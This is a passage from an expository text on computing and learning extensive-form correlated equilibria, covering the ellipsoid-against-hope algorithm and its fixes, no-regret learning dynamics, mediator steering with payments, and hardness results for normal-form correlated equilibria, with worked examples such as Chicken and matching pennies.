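For an EFCE, the opponent puts weights on trigger deviations. A player who ignores the mediator can follow exponentially many plans, but the opponent doesn't need a separate weight for each. It only needs to specify the total weight on each trigger and how that weight divides among the player's moves from there on, as a realisation plan divides probability. The opponent therefore chooses polynomially many weights.

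The mediator can't balance each information set separately, because a deviation at an early one also changes how often play reaches later ones. In Chicken with an exit, suppose the opponent gives player 1's deviations these weights:

- 2 on playing Out after reading "In"
- 1 on going In and then daring after reading "Out"
- 1 on yielding after reading "dare"

The mediator starts at the top of the game tree, recommending In with probability 1/3 and Out with probability 2/3. These probabilities balance the first two deviations, since 2 · 1/3 = 1 · 2/3.

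The mediator must sometimes recommend "dare" at the second information set, even though it would always recommend "yield" if that set were considered alone, because the only weight there is on switching from "dare" to "yield". The deviation from "Out" also adds ⅔ to "In, then dare". Two deviations with a total weight of 3 remove probability from "In, then dare", so it needs a probability of 2/9 to balance the addition (3 × 2/9 = ⅔). That leaves 1/9 for "In, then yield". The table shows the probability each deviation adds or removes, multiplied by its weight.

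| Deviation | Out | In, then yield | In, then dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| On "In", play Out | +6/9 | −2/9 | −4/9 |
| On "Out", go In and dare | −6/9 | 0 | +6/9 |
| On "dare", yield | 0 | +2/9 | −2/9 |
| **Total** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Every column adds up to 0, so the opponent's gain is 0 for any payoffs.

The same procedure works in larger trees. When the mediator reaches an information set, the probabilities above it are already known, and the balance equations for the moves there form a small linear system. The equation for the preceding move ensures that the solutions add up to the right total. This gives each player a behaviour strategy.

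Other players and chance affect only the expected payoffs in this calculation, and the cancellation works for any payoffs. The method uses only distributions that a mediator can draw from, so it never uses the table of joint probabilities that can fail in games with hidden chance moves.

### A program with no solution

Turning the proof into an algorithm starts with a linear program that is far too large to write down:

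maximise Σ μ(s) subject to Aμ + Bv ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0.

Here s runs over all profiles, and v contains bounds on what disobedient players can get, as in the small program for two players. The matrices A and B contain the coefficients of the incentive constraints. There are only polynomially many constraints but exponentially many variables μ(s).

The program leaves out the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. If it has any solution in which μ isn't all zeros, dividing μ and v by the sum of the μ(s) gives an EFCE. Multiplying that solution by ever larger numbers also makes the objective grow without limit. So an EFCE exists exactly when the maximum is infinite, which by duality means that the following dual program has no solution:

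Aᵀy ≤ −1, Bᵀy = 0 and y ≥ 0.

The variables y are the opponent's weights. The equations Bᵀy = 0 make the weights divide correctly along each disobedient plan. The inequalities Aᵀy ≤ −1 require the weighted gain from disobedience to be at least 1 for every profile the mediator might draw. No weights satisfy both conditions, because the mediator's independent answer makes the average gain 0, which is impossible if every gain is at least 1.

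Matching pennies is small enough to write out in full. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match, and loses 1 otherwise. Let y₁ and y₂ be the weights on player 1 switching from heads to tails and from tails to heads, and y₃ and y₄ the same for player 2. A switch always changes the player's payoff by 2, so the dual program is:

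| Profile | Condition |
|---|---|
| heads, heads | 2y₃ − 2y₁ ≥ 1 |
| heads, tails | 2y₁ − 2y₄ ≥ 1 |
| tails, tails | 2y₄ − 2y₂ ≥ 1 |
| tails, heads | 2y₂ − 2y₃ ≥ 1 |

Adding the four conditions gives 0 ≥ 4, so they have no common solution. Whenever a weighted sum of the conditions gives a contradiction, the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are equilibrium probabilities. Here the weights are equal, so the game's correlated equilibrium gives each of the four profiles probability ¼.

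To find an EFCE, we therefore need a short list of conditions that already contradict each other.

### Ellipsoid against hope

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed how to collect such a list for games with compact payoff descriptions. They run the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for linear programs, on a dual program known to have no solution, and call this "ellipsoid against hope".

The ellipsoid method keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that must contain a solution if there is one. At each step, it tests the region's centre. If the centre violates a condition, that condition rules out everything on one side of a plane, which is at least half the region, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. It doesn't need a list of all the conditions, only a subroutine, called a separation oracle, that finds one the centre violates. The number of steps depends on the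 number of variables and the size of the coefficients, but not on the number of conditions.

People normally use the method to find a point inside a set. Here the aim is instead to isolate conditions that prove the set is empty, as Farina explains in *Computation of exact equilibria* (2024).

The mediator's balancing answer serves as the oracle. Suppose the centre in matching pennies is y₁ = 1, y₂ = 0, y₃ = 1½ and y₄ = ½, which satisfies every condition except the last. Player 1 has no weight on leaving tails, so the mediator always recommends tails. Player 2 gets heads with probability ¼ and tails with probability ¾, because 1½·¼ = ½·¾. The weighted gain is −3 for "tails, heads" and 1 for "tails, tails", which averages 0. Averaging the two conditions in the same proportions gives

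1½·y₄ − y₂ − ½·y₃ ≥ 1.

Every solution would have to satisfy this new condition, but at the centre its left side is 0.

In a large game, such an average combines exponentially many conditions. But its coefficients are differences between expected payoffs, which a computer can calculate from the players' behaviour strategies by working through the game tree.

The whole algorithm is as follows:

1. Start with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a solution to the dual program, if there were one.
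2. Take the weights at its centre and calculate the behaviour strategies that cancel them.
3. Use these strategies to produce a condition that the centre violates, and shrink the ellipsoid.
4. Repeat until the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution.
5. Find a mixture of the collected strategies that satisfies all the incentive constraints.

The last step is a small linear program whose variables are the probabilities α₁, …, α_L of the L answers that the mediator has given. If we ran the ellipsoid method on the collected conditions alone, it would test the same centres, make the same cuts and again find no solution. The conditions therefore contradict each other, which means that a valid mixture of the answers must exist. The mediator can then draw an answer i with probability αᵢ, and draw each recommendation independently from the behaviour strategies in that answer. The recommendations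 are correlated because they all depend on i.

In Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's version, the dual program has a weight for every switch from one strategy to another, which would be far too many weights in a game tree. Huang and von Stengel adapted the method to EFCE by using trigger deviations instead of switches between whole strategies, and behaviour strategies to represent the answers compactly.

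### A flaw in the arithmetic

In 2010, Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar showed that the ellipsoid against hope algorithm can fail to find an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown explain in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* that Huang and von Stengel's algorithm has the same problem.

The size of the region where the ellipsoid method starts and the size at which it can stop both depend on how many digits the coefficients have. The averaged conditions can have coefficients with many more digits than the original ones. If 20 players each choose between two moves with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the probability of every profile has a denominator of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, even if all the payoffs are single-digit numbers. A run long enough for the original conditions may therefore be too short for the averaged ones, so the collected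 conditions might not contradict each other.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had noticed this and proposed rounding the probabilities at each step, but Stein and his colleagues showed that rounding was not enough for an exact equilibrium.

They also found a game where a longer run wouldn't help. The game has three interchangeable players with two moves each, and its payoffs are rational (fractions of whole numbers). When the opponent's weights are symmetric across the three players, the mediator's balancing answer is too. Only one correlated equilibrium of this game is a mixture of such symmetric independent answers, and its probabilities are irrational, so an algorithm that calculates with fractions can't output it.

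Like every game with rational payoffs, this game does have correlated equilibria with rational probabilities, because linear inequalities with rational coefficients define the set of correlated equilibria. The algorithm failed because it searched for an equilibrium of the wrong form. Stein and his colleagues slightly modified it so that it gets within ε of a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in log(1/ε) and the size of the game's description.

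Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw in 2010. Stein and his colleagues later withdrew their paper, but Jiang and Leyton-Brown believe its technical results are correct.

### Replacing random answers with definite ones

Jiang and Leyton-Brown's oracle returns the original condition for a single profile instead of an averaged condition, so the coefficients have no extra digits. If the weighted gain is 0 on average over the mediator's random answer, it must be 0 or less for at least one profile in that answer. The centre violates that profile's condition, which requires a gain of at least 1.

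There may be exponentially many profiles to search, but the oracle can settle one information set at a time:

1. Start with the behaviour strategies that make the average gain 0.
2. At the next information set, try each move in turn. Calculate the average gain if the player makes that move for certain and everything else stays the same.
3. Keep a move for which the average gain is 0 or less.
4. Continue until every information set has a definite move.

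Step 3 always succeeds because the current average is taken over the moves at that information set, so the moves can't all be above it. In matching pennies, player 1's move is already tails. The oracle tries heads for player 2, calculates a gain of −3 and returns the condition for "tails, heads". In the tree from the introduction with 91 points and 30 parallel decisions, the oracle needs at most 90 such calculations to pick one of about 32 billion profiles.

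With this oracle, Jiang and Leyton-Brown's algorithm finds an exact EFCE with rational probabilities, in which the mediator draws from only polynomially many profiles. The resulting EFCE is easy to store, draw from and check. Cheval and colleagues' argument, described earlier, shows that every EFCE has an equivalent with few profiles, but it doesn't provide a way to find those profiles.

The new oracle also avoids the problem posed by the game with three interchangeable players. It fixes the players' moves one at a time, so it can assign different moves to players in identical positions.

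The ellipsoid method stops when the region's volume is tiny, but a set of solutions can be completely flat and have no volume, so the method could miss it. For payoff tables, Jiang and Leyton-Brown fix this by requiring a gain of ρ instead of 1, where ρ is slightly above 1. If some weights met this stricter requirement, all weights in a small cube next to them would meet the original one. The cube has volume, so the method would have detected it. The stricter conditions therefore cannot all be met, and this is enough to extract an equilibrium.

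The algorithm can also be split between players who do not share their payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour noticed that the balancing answer depends only on the weights, so a coordinator can calculate it without knowing anyone's payoffs. The coordinator sends it to the players, and each sends back the coefficients for their own deviations. Jiang and Leyton-Brown showed that with their oracle, this procedure finds an exact correlated equilibrium of a payoff table using a polynomial amount of communication.

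### Good enough instead of best

Farina and Pipis (2024) generalised the method in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, partly because they found the original algorithm for EFCE "rather involved". In their framework, the mediator needs only a "good-enough response" to the opponent's weights, one that keeps the weighted gain at 0 or less.

An equilibrium can be found using fixed points. A deviation turns a player's random strategy x into another one, φ(x). If φ(x) = x, deviating doesn't change how the player behaves, so it can't bring a gain. In the earlier example with moves a and b, a player who is told a switches with probability 2/3, and a player who is told b switches with probability 1/3. If the player is told a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, the player still plays a with probability ⅓·⅓ + ⅔·⅓ = 1/3.

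Their theorem covers any game and any set of deviations that meet these conditions:

- A computer can calculate each player's expected payoffs efficiently when the players randomise independently.
- Each deviation is a linear function of the player's strategy, as trigger deviations are when we write strategies as realisation plans.
- For both strategies and deviations, a computer can efficiently tell whether a list of numbers describes a valid one, and if not, find a linear condition that it violates.

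Because φ is linear, φ(x) = x is a system of linear equations, so a fixed point is easy to find. To get a profile of pure strategies, Farina and Pipis write each player's random strategy as a mixture of a few pure strategies and try only those. If player p's strategy is a list of d_p numbers, d_p + 1 pure strategies are enough. The final equilibrium uses at most N profiles, where N is the sum of the squares of the d_p.

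The framework applies to EFCE and also gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for computing an exact linear correlated equilibrium, which is a stronger concept than EFCE. The tutorial chapter *Ellipsoid Against Hope* describes an extension to deviations that aren't linear in the player's strategy. The extension replaces the fixed point with a distribution over strategies whose average stays nearly the same after the deviation is applied. It finds this distribution by running a second ellipsoid method inside each step of the first.

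Asking for the mediator's best response instead would make the problem NP-hard. Farina and Pipis show this by letting each player in the satisfiability game first choose whether to play. If either refuses, both get 0. Suppose the opponent's deviations are for each player to refuse, whatever the mediator recommends. Refusing is worth 0, so the mediator's best response is to maximise the sum of the players' payoffs, and finding it would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. A good-enough response is easy to find, since the mediator can recommend that both players refuse.

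### Why it doesn't find a good equilibrium

It is tempting to add an objective, such as the sum of payoffs U(s), and run the same algorithm. The dual program then has an extra variable t and asks for the smallest t such that

U(s) − G(s, y) ≤ t for every profile s,

where G(s, y) is the weighted gain from disobeying when the mediator draws s. A profile with a gain of 0 no longer has to violate anything, because its payoff sum may be low. Even when all the weights are 0, the oracle has to decide whether any profile has a payoff sum above t. In the satisfiability game, that is the NP-hard problem itself.

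So the algorithm returns whichever equilibrium its cuts lead to. In the signalling game, refusing every student is an EFCE with a payoff sum of 6, and the algorithm does not favour the EFCE with a sum of 10 over it. Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest that the oracle could select profiles with high payoffs when more than one profile would work, but this heuristic doesn't guarantee a good result.

### Polynomial but slow

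The method is also a poor choice in practice, because the polynomial that bounds its running time has a high degree. For payoff tables, Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the number of steps is

(25N⁵ + 35N⁶)·ln u,

where N is the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of strategies and u is the largest payoff. Chicken has N = 8 and u = 7, which gives about 19 million steps for a game whose ordinary linear program has four variables. Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that they could tighten the estimate, but they only wanted to prove that it is polynomial.

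Farina and Pipis's bound for their more general method grows with N⁷. In Kuhn poker, each player has 13 sequences, so N = 2·13² = 338 and N⁷ is about 5·10¹⁷, which is then multiplied by a factor for the length of the coefficients. This is a worst-case bound, and the method might stop much earlier, but Farina and Pipis list finding a more practical algorithm of similar generality as an open problem.

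The ellipsoid method is better suited to high precision because the number of steps it needs to get within ε of an equilibrium grows with log(1/ε), while for standard learning methods it grows with 1/ε². Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 multiplies a learning method's rounds by a million, but only adds a fixed number of steps to the ellipsoid method. Farina still considers learning the most scalable approach to large games today, as long as a rough approximation is enough.

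## Can players learn to reach the equilibrium by repeated play?

Most of the algorithms described so far assume a central computer that knows everyone's payoffs. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Farina and colleagues, 2020) shows that players can also reach an EFCE without one, by playing the same game many times. Each player adjusts their play using only their own payoffs and what the others did. Game theorists call such learning uncoupled because no player's rule depends on another player's payoffs. The players' shared history correlates their play without a mediator.

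Dean Foster, Rakesh Vohra, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had proved similar results by 2000 for games written as payoff tables. By contrast, the known uncoupled dynamics reach Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games.

### Regret and trigger regret

Regret is how much more a player could have earned with hindsight. Suppose two people have played Chicken 30 times, with ten rounds each of yield–yield, yield–dare and dare–yield. Player 1 earned 10·6 + 10·2 = 80 in the 20 rounds where they yielded, and would have earned 10·7 + 10·0 = 70 by daring. Player 1 earned 70 in the ten rounds where they dared, and would have earned 60 by yielding. Player 1 therefore has no regret for either move.

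These comparisons are the incentive constraints of a correlated equilibrium, multiplied by 30. If a mediator now picked one of the 30 past rounds at random and told each player to repeat their own move from that round, both would obey. This conclusion depends on judging each move separately. Comparing a player's total only with what one fixed move would have earned in all 30 rounds tests for low external regret, which leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

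In a game tree, we can treat a player's plan for a round as a set of recommendations that the player gives themselves. The trigger regret for a move a at an information set I covers only the rounds in which the plan led to I and contained a there. It is the most that the player could have gained in those rounds by following one fixed plan p from I onwards:

R(I, a) = max over p of Σ [Vₜ(I, p) − Vₜ(I, sₜ)].

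Here sₜ is the player's plan in round t. Vₜ(I, p) is the payoff from the leaves below I if the player follows p and the others play as they did in round t, averaged over chance moves. It is 0 if the others' plans don't lead to I.

Suppose player 1 in Chicken with an exit went In all 30 times, with the same results as before, and earned 150. Always leaving would have earned 135. Going In and then either always yielding or always daring would have earned 140. The trigger regret for "In" is therefore 140 − 150 = −10, or −⅓ per round, which is the difference between 4⅔ and 5 in the earlier table of trigger deviations.

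### Why low regret means equilibrium

The agreement between the two numbers holds in every game. Let μ be the record of play, which gives each profile a probability equal to the fraction of rounds in which the players played it. For any trigger and any plan p, the average gain over T rounds is

(1/T)·Σₜ [Vₜ(I, p) − Vₜ(I, sₜ)] = Σ μ(s)·[Vₛ(I, p) − Vₛ(I, sᵢ)],

where s is a profile, sᵢ is the player's own plan in it, and both sums cover only plans that contain a at I. The two sides are equal because a round affects the sum only through its profile, so we can group the rounds with the same profile. The right side is what the player would gain from the trigger deviation if a mediator drew from μ. If every player's average trigger regret is at most ε, no trigger deviation gains more than ε, and the record is an ε-EFCE.

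The guarantee applies to the record of play across all rounds, not to any single round. In each round the players randomise independently, and their strategies may never converge. To use the equilibrium afterwards, a mediator can draw a past round at random and privately recommend its moves to the players at each decision point.

### Learning which deviation to make

A regret minimiser is a procedure that picks an option each round, observes how good every option was, and keeps its regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. A simple example is Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, which picks each option with probability proportional to its accumulated regret and ignores options with negative regret.

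Ordinary regret minimisers compete with fixed options, whereas trigger regret compares a player's plans with altered versions of the same plans. In 2008, Geoffrey Gordon, Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks gave a general method for using an ordinary regret minimiser to minimise regret of the second kind. Each round, the regret minimiser chooses a deviation φ instead of a plan, and the player then plays a strategy x that φ leaves unchanged (φ(x) = x). Since φ earns exactly what x earns, the regret minimiser's regret for not choosing another deviation equals the player's regret for not deviating in that way.

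Gordon and his colleagues also introduced the idea of a player who obeys recommendations until a trigger arrives. Miroslav Dudík and Gordon used this idea in a 2009 algorithm for computing EFCEs, but Farina and colleagues note that the algorithm was centralised and relied on a form of random sampling that limits its use in large games. There was still no fast, uncoupled method that handled all the trigger deviations of a game tree.

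The journal version of the 2020 work, by Farina and colleagues, supplies one. Each player does the following every round:

1. For each trigger, a separate regret minimiser picks a plan to follow after that trigger.
2. Another regret minimiser puts a weight on each trigger. The plans and weights together form one mixed deviation φ.
3. The player computes a strategy x with φ(x) = x, working down the tree, then draws a plan from x and plays it.
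4. The player works out how well the alternatives would have done and updates all the regret minimisers.

Each non-empty sequence has only one trigger, so the number of regret minimisers stays manageable. There could still be exponentially many plans in step 1. Farina and colleagues handle them with counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method from computer poker that splits the choice of a plan into a small choice at each information set.

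### One round with two decisions

In Chicken with an exit, player 1 has two decisions and four triggers. Suppose the accumulated regrets for Out, In, yield and dare are 4, 2, 2 and 0. Regret matching turns them into weights of ½, ¼, ¼ and 0. Suppose also that the first regret minimiser currently outputs going In and yielding when the plan is Out, the second outputs Out when the plan is In, the third outputs dare when the plan is yield, and the fourth outputs yield when the plan is dare.

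Player 1 starts at the top of the tree. The deviation moves half of Out's probability to In, and a quarter of In's probability to Out. The two shifts cancel if ½·x(Out) = ¼·x(In), so Out has probability 1/3 and In has 2/3.

At the second decision, the third trigger moves a quarter of the probability of "In, then yield" to "In, then dare". "In, then dare" loses a quarter of its own probability to Out. The two must therefore be equally likely, which makes all three reduced strategies (Out, "In, then yield" and "In, then dare") equally likely.

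Player 1 draws one of the three strategies and plays it. If player 2's plan in this round is to yield, player 1's strategies are worth 4½, 6 and 7. The trigger "Out" would have gained x(Out)·(6 − 4½) = ½, and the table shows the calculation for all four triggers.

| Trigger | Plan after it | Old weight | Gain this round | New regret | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | In, then yield | ½ | ½ | 4½ | 0.60 |
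| In | Out | ¼ | −1⅓ | ⅔ | 0.09 |
| yield | dare | ¼ | ⅓ | 2⅓ | 0.31 |
| dare | yield | 0 | −⅓ | −⅓ | 0 |

The gains multiplied by the old weights sum to ½·½ − ¼·1⅓ + ¼·⅓ = 0, because φ doesn't change x. Huang and von Stengel's algorithm balances the gains in the same way, but with weights chosen by an imaginary opponent instead of weights that come from the player's own regrets.

If the plans after each trigger stayed the same, player 1 would go In with probability 0.87 in the next round instead of 0.67. But the plans also change. Daring after In would have earned more than yielding, so the regret minimiser for "Out" shifts towards daring. Player 2 meanwhile runs the same procedure with their own payoffs.

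### How long it takes

A round takes time proportional to the square of the number of the player's sequences, plus the time to solve one balance problem per information set. After T rounds, the record is an ε-EFCE with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = D·(2H + √(8·ln(n/δ))) / √T.

D is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, H is the number of points in the tree, and n is the number of players. The term with δ accounts for unlucky random draws of the players' plans. The record converges to an EFCE with probability 1 as the number of rounds grows.

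The proof still works if H is only the largest number of sequences any player has. In Kuhn poker that number is 13, and payoffs range from −2 to 2. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 99% probability, the players would need about 170 million rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and experiments suggest learning is usually much faster.

### The first algorithm and its experiments

The 2020 algorithm by Celli and colleagues works without fixed points. Each player builds a plan from the top of the tree, including moves at information sets that the plan's earlier moves rule out. If the plan leads to an information set, a minimiser of internal regret picks the move there, judging each move separately as we did in Chicken. If an earlier move rules the information set out, a minimiser of external regret picks the move instead, and there is a separate minimiser for each earlier move that could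 have ruled it out.

In Chicken with an exit, player 1 needs three regret minimisers. The first chooses between Out and In. The second chooses between yield and dare when the plan is to play In, and the third chooses between yield and dare when the plan is to play Out.

The third one is necessary even though it picks a move that player 1 will never play. The trigger regret for "Out" compares leaving with going In and then choosing well. It is at most the regret for not going In, if the plan's second move would have followed, plus the regret for that second move, so it stays small if both of those do. Celli and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to an EFCE with probability 1, but they did not prove how fast.

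They tested it on the following games, as well as on Battleship with a two-by-two grid and three rounds. The sizes are per player.

| Game | Players | Information sets | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 cards | 3 | 12 | 25 |
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 3 | 16 | 33 |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards | 2 | 213 | 262 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 2 | 8,716 | 10,649 |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards | 3 | 837 | 934 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 3 | 3,294 | 7,687 |

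Over at most 10,000 rounds, with 50 random seeds per game, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. This is much faster than the 1/√T rate that Farina and colleagues later proved for their own version of the algorithm. Battleship was harder, which Celli and colleagues attribute to equilibria that mix many strategy profiles.

The same runs also approximate a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), since every EFCE is an NFCCE. In the Leduc game, the algorithm came within 0.1 of an NFCCE in about nine hours. Earlier NFCCE methods had failed to get that close within 24 hours on a Leduc game with about an eighth as many information sets.

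### Faster learning when everyone cooperates in it

A player facing arbitrary opponents generally can't guarantee that total regret over T rounds grows more slowly than √T, or that average regret falls faster than 1/√T. If everyone uses a suitable learning rule, the others' strategies change gradually, so a player can do better by predicting that the next round will resemble the last.

This requires the fixed point x to change gradually too, so that a small shift in the weights on the triggers doesn't make the player's strategy jump. Ioannis Anagnostides and co-authors established this stability in *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) by analysing how the steady state of the underlying Markov chain responds to small changes. Their dynamics reach an error of order T^(−3/4).

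Later that year, *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) reduced each player's trigger regret to order log T, so the error shrinks as (log T)/T. The table illustrates these rates, ignoring the constants, which depend on the game.

| Error after T rounds | Rounds for an error of 0.001 | Rounds for an error of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| T^(−3/4) | 10,000 | 100 million |
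| (log T)/T | about 9,100 | about 17 million |

Rounds also take less computation for the coarse concept EFCCE, because the fixed point has an explicit formula. Suppose a coarse deviation replaces player 1's first move, whatever it was, with a draw from a distribution q. The distribution of the first move then stays unchanged only if it was already q. Further down the tree, the fixed point is a weighted average of the plans' probabilities, so the player never has to solve a balance problem.

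### What a player has to observe

In step 4, the player calculates what every alternative would have earned. That requires knowing the other players' whole plans, including moves they never got to make. If player 1 leaves in Chicken with an exit, player 2 makes no move, but player 1 still needs to know whether player 2 would have dared. A computer that simulates all the players has access to these plans, but people or firms playing a real game would usually see only what happened.

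A player can instead estimate the missing payoffs from the payoff they received. After each round, they divide that payoff by the probability with which they chose the moves leading to it, and record 0 for everything else. In the round above, player 1 had a 1/3 chance of drawing "In, then dare". They would record 7/(1/3) = 21 for that plan if they drew it and 0 if they didn't, so the estimate averages 7, the correct value.

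The estimates are right on average but noisy, especially for moves the player rarely makes. In 2022, Ziang Song, Song Mei and Yu Bai published algorithms for learning an EFCE from this kind of feedback, as did a second team led by Bai.

### Some equilibrium, but not always a good one

Low trigger regret guarantees an EFCE, but not any particular one. For example, if the student always sends X and the professor always refuses, neither has any regret, so under the learning rules they have no reason to move to an equilibrium that is better for both.

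Celli and colleagues ran their algorithm 100 times on a two-player version of Goofspiel in which the prizes come in a known order. The runs ended with different payoffs. The researchers describe the welfare as "not too far" from the optimum, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

The regret methods for optimal equilibria avoid the problem by making the mediator one of the learners, but they require the players' payoffs to be known. Yorulmaz and Başar showed how a mediator who doesn't know the payoffs can steer players towards the best EFCE by paying them.

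### Steering learners with payments

The mediator in this setting knows the game tree, the probabilities of chance moves and its own objective, but not the players' payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. It can make recommendations and payments but can't impose fines. After each round, it sees only the path of play. The players can use any learning rule with low regret.

Before each round, the mediator also announces a label, which Yorulmaz and Başar call a context. Each player must keep a separate memory for each label and have low regret over the rounds with that label. This lets the mediator run experiments under one label without disturbing what the players have learned under others.

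The experiments measure how much a player loses by choosing one move over another. Take Chicken with all payoffs divided by 7, where player 1 loses 1/7, or about 0.14, by yielding when player 2 yields. To find this loss, the mediator first pays player 2 an extra 2 for yielding, which is more than any payoff in the game, so player 2 soon yields almost every time. The mediator then offers player 1 a payment for yielding. If the payment exceeds the loss, a player with low regret must eventually yield in most rounds.

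The mediator starts with a range from 0 to 1 for the loss and tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75. A payment very close to the true loss could give an unclear result, but at most one of the two can be that close. Here player 1 yields at both payments, so the loss is at most about 0.3, after allowing for mistakes during learning. The mediator then repeats the test on the smaller range. If each player's regret after N rounds is at most √N, each of the first two tests takes 9,216 rounds.

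Game trees add two difficulties. First, the mediator can't see what players would have done off the path, so it pays the tested player extra if someone else strays from the prescribed plan. Otherwise, the tested player might avoid a move because others could make mistakes. Second, an information set may be hard to reach. If play gets there with probability ρ, the required number of rounds grows with 1/ρ².

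The mediator can learn, for each information set, how much better one move is than another when everyone follows a given plan afterwards. These differences determine the gain from every trigger deviation, so the mediator doesn't have to learn the payoff at every leaf. If each difference is accurate to within ε, the estimated largest gain is off by at most 2ε times the largest number of information sets that any player has.

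### Learning, computing and steering at once

The full algorithm runs these tests in some rounds and makes recommendations in the others. Meanwhile, it keeps improving the recommendations with the latest estimates, by maximising its objective minus a penalty for violated incentive constraints. For two players and 100 million rounds, the settings are:

- The mediator spends T^(3/4), or 1 million, of the rounds on tests.
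- In the other rounds, it pays each player T^(−1/8), or 0.1, if everyone obeys.
- If someone disobeys, it pays each player who did obey 16·T^(1/8), or 160.

The large payment makes following the advice attractive even to a player who fears that the others will disobey. Once everyone has learned to follow the advice, the mediator seldom has to make the payment.

Yorulmaz and Başar proved three bounds that hold with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. Over T rounds, the average payment to each player shrinks as T^(−1/8). The difference between the actual outcomes and those under full obedience shrinks as T^(−1/4), and so does the shortfall from the best EFCE of the game without payments. Halving the bound on the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds, and halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many. Total payments keep growing, but more slowly than the number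 of rounds.

A 2024 method by Zhang and co-authors needed only the path of play to steer players towards a known equilibrium, but it needed their full strategies to find the equilibrium at the same time. Yorulmaz and Başar's result removes that requirement for EFCE, under their assumption about separate memories.

They tested the algorithm on two small games. In the first, a Stag Hunt, two players each get 1 if both hunt the stag and 0.6 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 0.7. Over 20 runs, the players learned to obey almost at once, while the recommendations moved more slowly towards hunting the stag. This was an easy case because hunting the stag together is already a Nash equilibrium. In the second game, two-player Kuhn poker, the shortfall, the payments and the disobedience all declined over 50,000 steering rounds, after an unstable start.

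The mediator cannot handle larger games because it keeps a probability for every profile of pure strategies and runs tests for each one. Kuhn poker has 64·64 = 4,096 profiles, so there are up to 98,304 separate quantities to measure.

A more compact method could help in some games, but probably not in all. If steering took polynomial time in every game, a computer could simulate the mediator and the learners to approximate the best EFCE closely enough to decide, in polynomial time, whether a formula is satisfiable.

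The assumption about separate memories is also strong. A player who carries habits from the test rounds into the steering rounds can have low regret overall but not under each label, and the theorem doesn't cover such players. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as future work.

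## Do stronger forms of correlated equilibrium stay tractable?

A disobedient player in an EFCE can use only the slips they have already opened. Stricter concepts let that player use more of the drawn plan, so the mediator has more deviations to deter. In Aumann's NFCE, the player reads the whole plan and can replace it with any other. The practical advantage of an NFCE is that the mediator contacts each player only once, before play. But the best NFCE is much harder to compute than the best EFCE, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds even one exact NFCE in every game tree. The linear correlated equilibrium lies between EFCE and NFCE and is still easy to find.

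### A pursuit game before the logic puzzle

Von Stengel and Forges proved in 2008 that the best NFCE is NP-hard to find even with two players and no chance moves. They reused the satisfiability game, but replaced its chance move with an opening pursuit game that forces player 2 to pick the clause at random. A simplified version for a formula with m clauses works as follows:

1. Player 1 either waits or names a clause.
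2. Player 2 picks a clause without seeing what player 1 did.
3. If player 1 named a clause, the game ends. Player 2 pays player 1 m if it was the clause player 2 picked, and nothing otherwise.
4. If player 1 waited, the players continue as in the satisfiability game, and both get 1 if the literal that player 2 picks from the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

The payoffs can sum to 2 only if player 1 waits and the literal is true. Suppose an NFCE always achieves this. Player 1 reads a plan that says "wait" and gives a truth value for every variable. If, given this plan, player 2 picks some clause with probability p, naming that clause is worth m·p to player 1, while waiting is worth 1. Player 1 would deviate if any clause had probability above 1/m, so all m clauses must be equally likely. Since player 2 finds a true literal in each clause, player 1's truth values satisfy the formula.

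If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator can recommend a satisfying assignment, a random clause and a true literal from that clause. An NFCE with a payoff sum of 2 therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

For example, the formula (x) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y) is unsatisfiable. If player 1's plan makes x and y true, the last clause is false. To keep both payoffs at 1, player 2 would have to avoid that clause, so at least one of the other two would be picked with probability at least ½. Naming that clause would give player 1 an expected payoff of at least 3·½ = 1.5, so player 1 would name it instead of waiting.

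The same game has an EFCE with a payoff of 1 for each player, whatever the formula. The mediator tells player 1 to wait, draws a clause at random, recommends one of its literals to player 2, and writes the matching truth value on player 1's slip for that variable. When player 1 reads "wait", all clauses are equally likely, so naming one is worth no more than waiting. Player 1 opens the slip with the truth value only after the chance to name a clause has passed. The truth values in each draw have to satisfy only one clause, so the mediator never has to find an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

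### When the best equilibrium needs a billion profiles

The best NFCE is even harder to compute in games with chance moves and any number of players. Cheval and colleagues proved that deciding whether an NFCE in such a game can reach a given objective value is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

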